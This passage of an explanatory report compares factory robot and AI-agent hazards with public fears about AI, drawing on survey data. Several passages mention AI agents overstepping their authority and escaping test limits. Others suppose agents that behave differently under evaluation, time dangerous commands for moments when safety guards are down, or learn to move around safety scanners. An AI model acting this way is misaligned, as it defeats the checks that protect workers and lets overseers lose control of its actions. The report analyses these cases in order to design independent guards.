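| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, June–July 2026 | What impact will AI have over ten years on privacy? On jobs? | 69% negative for privacy, 58% for jobs |
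| BetaNews | US adults, 2025 | Is AI just the latest technology, or a new kind that threatens harm? | 49% for each |
| European Commission | 26,415 people in 27 EU countries, April–May 2024 | How do you perceive robots and AI in the workplace? | 62% positively, 32% negatively |
| Stanford HAI | Worldwide, 2025 | Do AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks? Do they make you nervous? | 59% more benefits, 52% nervous |

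Concern in the United States rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since, although the Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it worded the 2021 question differently. But concern is still growing among young adults. Gallup (2026) reports that 47% of Americans under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

Job loss is the most consistent fear. In Britain, six in ten people think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five think it will cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Two thirds of Europeans in the European Commission's survey expected a net loss of jobs, though that share had fallen by eight percentage points since 2017. Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In February and March 2026, 29% of Americans, or about four in ten of those with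 a job, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they worried about losing work or hours to AI.

People also worry about misuse. Jobs, privacy and criminal misuse are the top concerns in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), though a campaign group has an interest in such a result. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. That distrust is relevant to factories because the employer chooses the machine and decides when to update it.

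These figures barely measure fear of losing control of AI. Gallup's answer option that AI "threatens to harm humans and society" comes closest, but someone worried about fake videos or layoffs could choose it too. None of the 13 areas in the Annenberg questionnaire concerns loss of control or physical injury. Jobs and privacy are therefore prominent partly because of what the pollsters asked.

The European Commission's interviewers gave surgical robots and automatic supermarket tills as examples of robots, so some of the 62% with a positive view may not have been thinking of factory robots. In response to a separate, more direct question about safety, 67% approved of using digital technologies, including AI, to improve workers' safety and security.

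### What workers say

Few workers have first-hand experience of robots that make decisions. *OSH Pulse 2025*, a telephone survey of 25,688 workers for the EU's workplace-safety agency, found that 6% use machines or robots that "can think and make decisions" and 3% interact with robots (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025). The 3% is roughly 770 people across 27 countries, too few for firm conclusions about any one industry.

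Workers in this survey more often mentioned pace and isolation. Of those surveyed, 48% said digital technologies set the speed of their work, and 30% said the technologies resulted in them working alone. Digital technologies here include laptops, so these figures aren't specific to working beside robots. They do suggest a hazard that a protective stop can't prevent, because a machine that sets a faster pace can cause strains without hitting anyone.

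In an MIT survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, 44.9% expected automation to make their jobs safer, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Automation Has a Positive Impact on Workplace Safety, Global Workers Say* (2024). Assembly Magazine reports that 75% of US workers in another survey, run by the organiser of a robot trade fair, believed that robots reduce injuries by taking over tasks such as heavy lifting. The statement as reported did not cover collisions.

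Workers who already have robots around them tend to like robots more and to expect more job losses. *It's not all Bad* (Schneiders and Papachristos, 2022) compared 62 North American industrial workers who had robots at work with 32 who did not. On a scale from 1 (very positive) to 4 (very negative), those with robots rated them 1.61 on average, and those without rated them 2.06. Workers with robots also agreed more strongly that robots steal jobs, at 2.76 out of 4 compared with 2.25. The two groups did not differ significantly in "fear of robots", which referred to losing a job rather than to injury.

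Schneiders and Papachristos conclude that exposure to robots improves people's opinion of them, but their data fit other explanations equally well. Employers may bring in robots where the staff already like new technology, and workers whom robots have replaced or badly injured are no longer there to answer. The participants also came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 34 of the original 128 failed the attention checks.

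The European Commission found a similar gap. 79% of people who knew how their employer uses digital technologies viewed robots and AI at work positively, compared with 46% of those who didn't. But managers and people in large companies also had more positive views, and they are probably better informed about what their employer does.

It is unclear whether giving workers a say changes their views of automation. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), the paper behind the MIT survey, reports an experiment in which the prospect of financial incentives improved those views, but the prospect of more influence over how automation is used had no significant effect. Schneiders and Papachristos summarise interviews with 17 assembly workers which suggested that participation does matter for acceptance. Consultation can improve safety even if it leaves opinions unchanged, because operators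 know which shortcuts people take past the robot.

People's fear of a robot is a poor measure of its danger. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), average fear rose from 1.18 to 1.67 out of 6 as the arm's speed rose from 60 to 180 degrees per second. At those speeds, the tip of an arm extended 1 metre moves at about 1.0 and 3.1 metres per second. The formula for power and force limiting gives three times the peak force at the higher speed. For the 10 kg robot in the earlier example, the peak force at the higher speed is about five times the impact limit for the chest. Participants may have stayed calm because they trusted the experimenters, as workers may trust the guard.

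Speed and path had the largest overall influence on how safe people felt near a mobile robot in *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026). A learned controller may vary the path from one trip to the next, so people could feel less safe around the robot even if its stopping distance stays the same.

### The risks side by side

The table sets three factory risks above three public fears. The entries on reach and speed are rough judgements.

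| Risk | How harm happens | People one failure can reach | How fast | Can people stop it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller moves a machine wrongly | Impact, trapping, burns or a dropped load | Usually one or two | Under a second | Usually, with a separate stop | Laboratory robots show the mechanisms; no known injury clearly traced to one |
| AI agent changes plant settings | Fire, unexpected restart or missed inspection | A crew, or neighbours of a hazardous plant | Seconds to months | Yes, if someone notices or an independent guard acts | Agents overstepped in 2026, outside factories |
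| Faulty update to a robot fleet | The same wrong movement at many sites | A few at each site | Hours to spread | Yes, by halting the fleet and restoring the old version | Mostly reasoning from how updates work |
| Job loss | Employers need fewer people | Whole occupations | Months to years | Only through business decisions or policy | Widely expected; experts disagree about its size |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI for fraud, spying or attacks | Thousands or more | Minutes to months | Partly | Documented attacks |
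| Loss of control | A capable system pursues a goal against people's wishes | Possibly everyone | Unknown | The fear is that nobody could | Agents have escaped limits in tests; a catastrophe is hypothetical |

A robot that works perfectly can still replace a welder, and a better safety controller doesn't prevent that. A company that proves its robot won't hurt anyone therefore hasn't addressed job loss, the worry that most people report.

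The evidence for loss of control has the same weakness as the laboratory evidence on learned controllers. OpenAI's July test shows that agents can pursue a task in ways their developers did not approve, but it does not show how likely such behaviour is to lead to a catastrophe.

### Is factory AI a different thing from the AI people fear?

Many engineers would say that public fears of autonomous AI don't apply to factory controllers, and for most controllers they have a good case. The ENEOS model can only set two valves, so even if training had produced a thoroughly bad policy, it could not copy itself, send a message or persuade an operator. The separate stop on a robot arm also works the same way however capable the controller is.

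General-purpose models weaken the part of this argument that relies on narrow tasks. Researchers have used a vision-language model, which can also answer questions and write text, to control a robot through hundreds of benchmark tasks. Such a model has learned about far more than the task it is given, but it can do harm only through the outputs that the installation provides. If the plant connects it only to joint commands behind an independent speed limit, it has no more ways to act than a narrow controller, though adding a network account would give it many more.

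AI agents are a harder case because companies want them to connect systems. Suppose an agent has to cut a paint shop's energy costs. It slows the ventilation fans at night, moves a large batch to the night shift, when electricity is cheap, and postpones a filter change. Each step stays within the limits of one system, but together they could let solvent vapour build up. The shop therefore needs a separate vapour detector that can shut off the paint supply.

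Software updates weaken the claim that a factory failure harms only one or two people, because one faulty update can affect many robots. Suppose an update makes each of 500 robot arms swing towards an occupied aisle once in 10,000 hours. If each arm runs for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet makes 200 such swings a year. A separate safety stop that fails once in 100,000 activations would miss one swing about every 500 years. If the same update also disabled the stop, all 200 swings could hit someone, unless the supplier halted the fleet first.

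The distinction between factory risks and public fears of autonomous AI holds well for a controller that no longer learns, on a machine with an independent guard. It holds poorly for an agent that can write to several systems, and it fails if the software can alter the guard. A buyer can check which case applies from the list of what the model can write to, without judging how intelligent the model is.

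### Is factory AI a small version of the same danger?

The opposite claim is also partly right, because factory risks and the risks people fear from advanced AI share some causes. The robot in the earlier two-route example took the path past the aisle because its reward counted parts and left out people. Fears about advanced AI often start from the same error, an objective that omits something people care about. Another shared cause is an agent exceeding its authority, whether by postponing safety inspections or by leaving its test environment.

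Factory risks bear little resemblance to public fears about strategic behaviour in AI. A system behaves strategically if it chooses actions based on how it expects people to respond, for example by behaving well only during tests or by disabling a stop to avoid correction. A robot arm can appear to do this, for instance when a penalty for protective stops teaches it to move around the safety scanner's field. Engineers could investigate by enlarging the field without retraining the controller. An arm that had only learned a path that avoided the penalty would keep following it and trigger stops. The test is less clear if the controller receives the scanner's signal as an input, because the arm may have learned a general response to that signal.

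Calculations about guards usually assume that dangerous commands and guard failures are independent. Suppose a stop is out of order 1% of the time. If dangerous commands arrive at random, about one in 100 gets through. If the controller issued them only while the stop was out of order, all of them would get through, even though the stop was just as reliable. A stop's published failure rate therefore gives much less assurance against a system that strategically chooses when to issue dangerous commands.

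Ordinary learning can produce a milder form of this problem. Some light curtains switch off briefly so that a pallet can pass. A robot that learns online and loses reward each time it is stopped may learn to make its fastest movements while the curtain is off, because the curtain can't stop it then. This involves no strategy, but it means the curtain is off when it is most needed. Comparing the arm's speed with the curtain on and off would reveal the pattern.

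Strategic behaviour is a more realistic concern for AI agents. The cybersecurity agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. An agent with broad permissions might also be able to detect when a safety guard is down for maintenance, which is a reason to withhold the maintenance status of safety equipment from agents that don't need it.

Another difference is how far the harm can spread. A robot arm can harm people only within its reach or where a thrown part lands. A capable AI system with internet access might act through many computers at once, so no single switch would be certain to stop it. Some factories can also harm people beyond the site, but that danger predates AI. A butadiene leak could injure a plant's neighbours whether a person, a conventional controller or a learned one had opened the valve. A mechanical relief valve or a manual shut-off can still limit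 the damage.

Factory AI shares some causes of risk with the autonomous AI that people fear, but it is misleading to treat the remedies as the same. Being able to stop a robot reliably is weak evidence that people could control a far more capable system, and an agent's escape from a laboratory test is little help in estimating how often a palletising robot will hit someone.

### Does attention to dramatic scenarios crowd out machine hazards?

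Concern about autonomous AI could draw attention away from factory risks where both compete for the same people and money. If managers ask a factory's only safety engineer to investigate whether a robot could "turn against" its operators, the engineer has less time to check that maintenance workers can padlock the main switch. Many robot deaths happened during maintenance, so this would be a poor use of the engineer's time. Research on advanced AI at a university or an AI company mostly uses different staff and budgets, so it need not reduce factory inspections.

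The World Risk Poll conducted more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories in 2025 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *The hidden consensus on climate change*, 2026). About 610 million people, or 16% of the world's workforce, reported serious harm at work within two years (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *The Quiet Hazards*, 2026). Respondents decided for themselves what counted as serious harm, and some will have meant psychological harm.

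The foundation places workplace hazards among the risks that cause a lot of harm but comparatively little worry. That fits the idea that people overlook ordinary dangers. But the poll's ten hazards did not include AI, so the result can't show that worry about AI displaced worry about workplace hazards. People may get used to familiar risks, as the foundation suggests they do with some weather hazards.

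Trends over time don't show displacement either. Between 2023 and 2025, worry about harm at work changed by no more than one percentage point worldwide, while reported harm fell from 18% to 16% worldwide and by seven points in Northern America. If fear of AI were badly undermining workplace safety, harm would more likely have risen. But this is a weak test, because American concern about AI also barely changed in those two years, and a problem in the few workplaces that use robots might not show up in a global average.

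Time for risk assessments seems scarce. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) calls risk assessment a critical bottleneck as more robots work without fences. The bottleneck makes it plausible that fears about AI compete for assessors' time, but the spread of fenceless robots alone could explain it.

Worry about AI can also lead companies to fund ordinary protection. A company that distrusts a learned controller may add a scanner, a restart interlock and a lockable power switch. All three also protect workers from faults in programmed machines and from simple mistakes. The money is less useful if the company spends it only on explaining the model's decisions while people can still walk into the cell through a gap in the fence.

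To test directly whether fear of runaway AI crowds out routine safety work, researchers could track safety engineers' working hours before and after a widely reported AI incident. They would also count the missing guards and failed lockouts that inspectors found in the same factories over that period. In a separate experiment, they could give half of a group of plant managers a story about runaway AI, then ask all of them to divide a fixed safety budget. Lower spending on guards and maintenance by those who read the story would be evidence of crowding out, while higher spending on independent stops would mean the story had helped.
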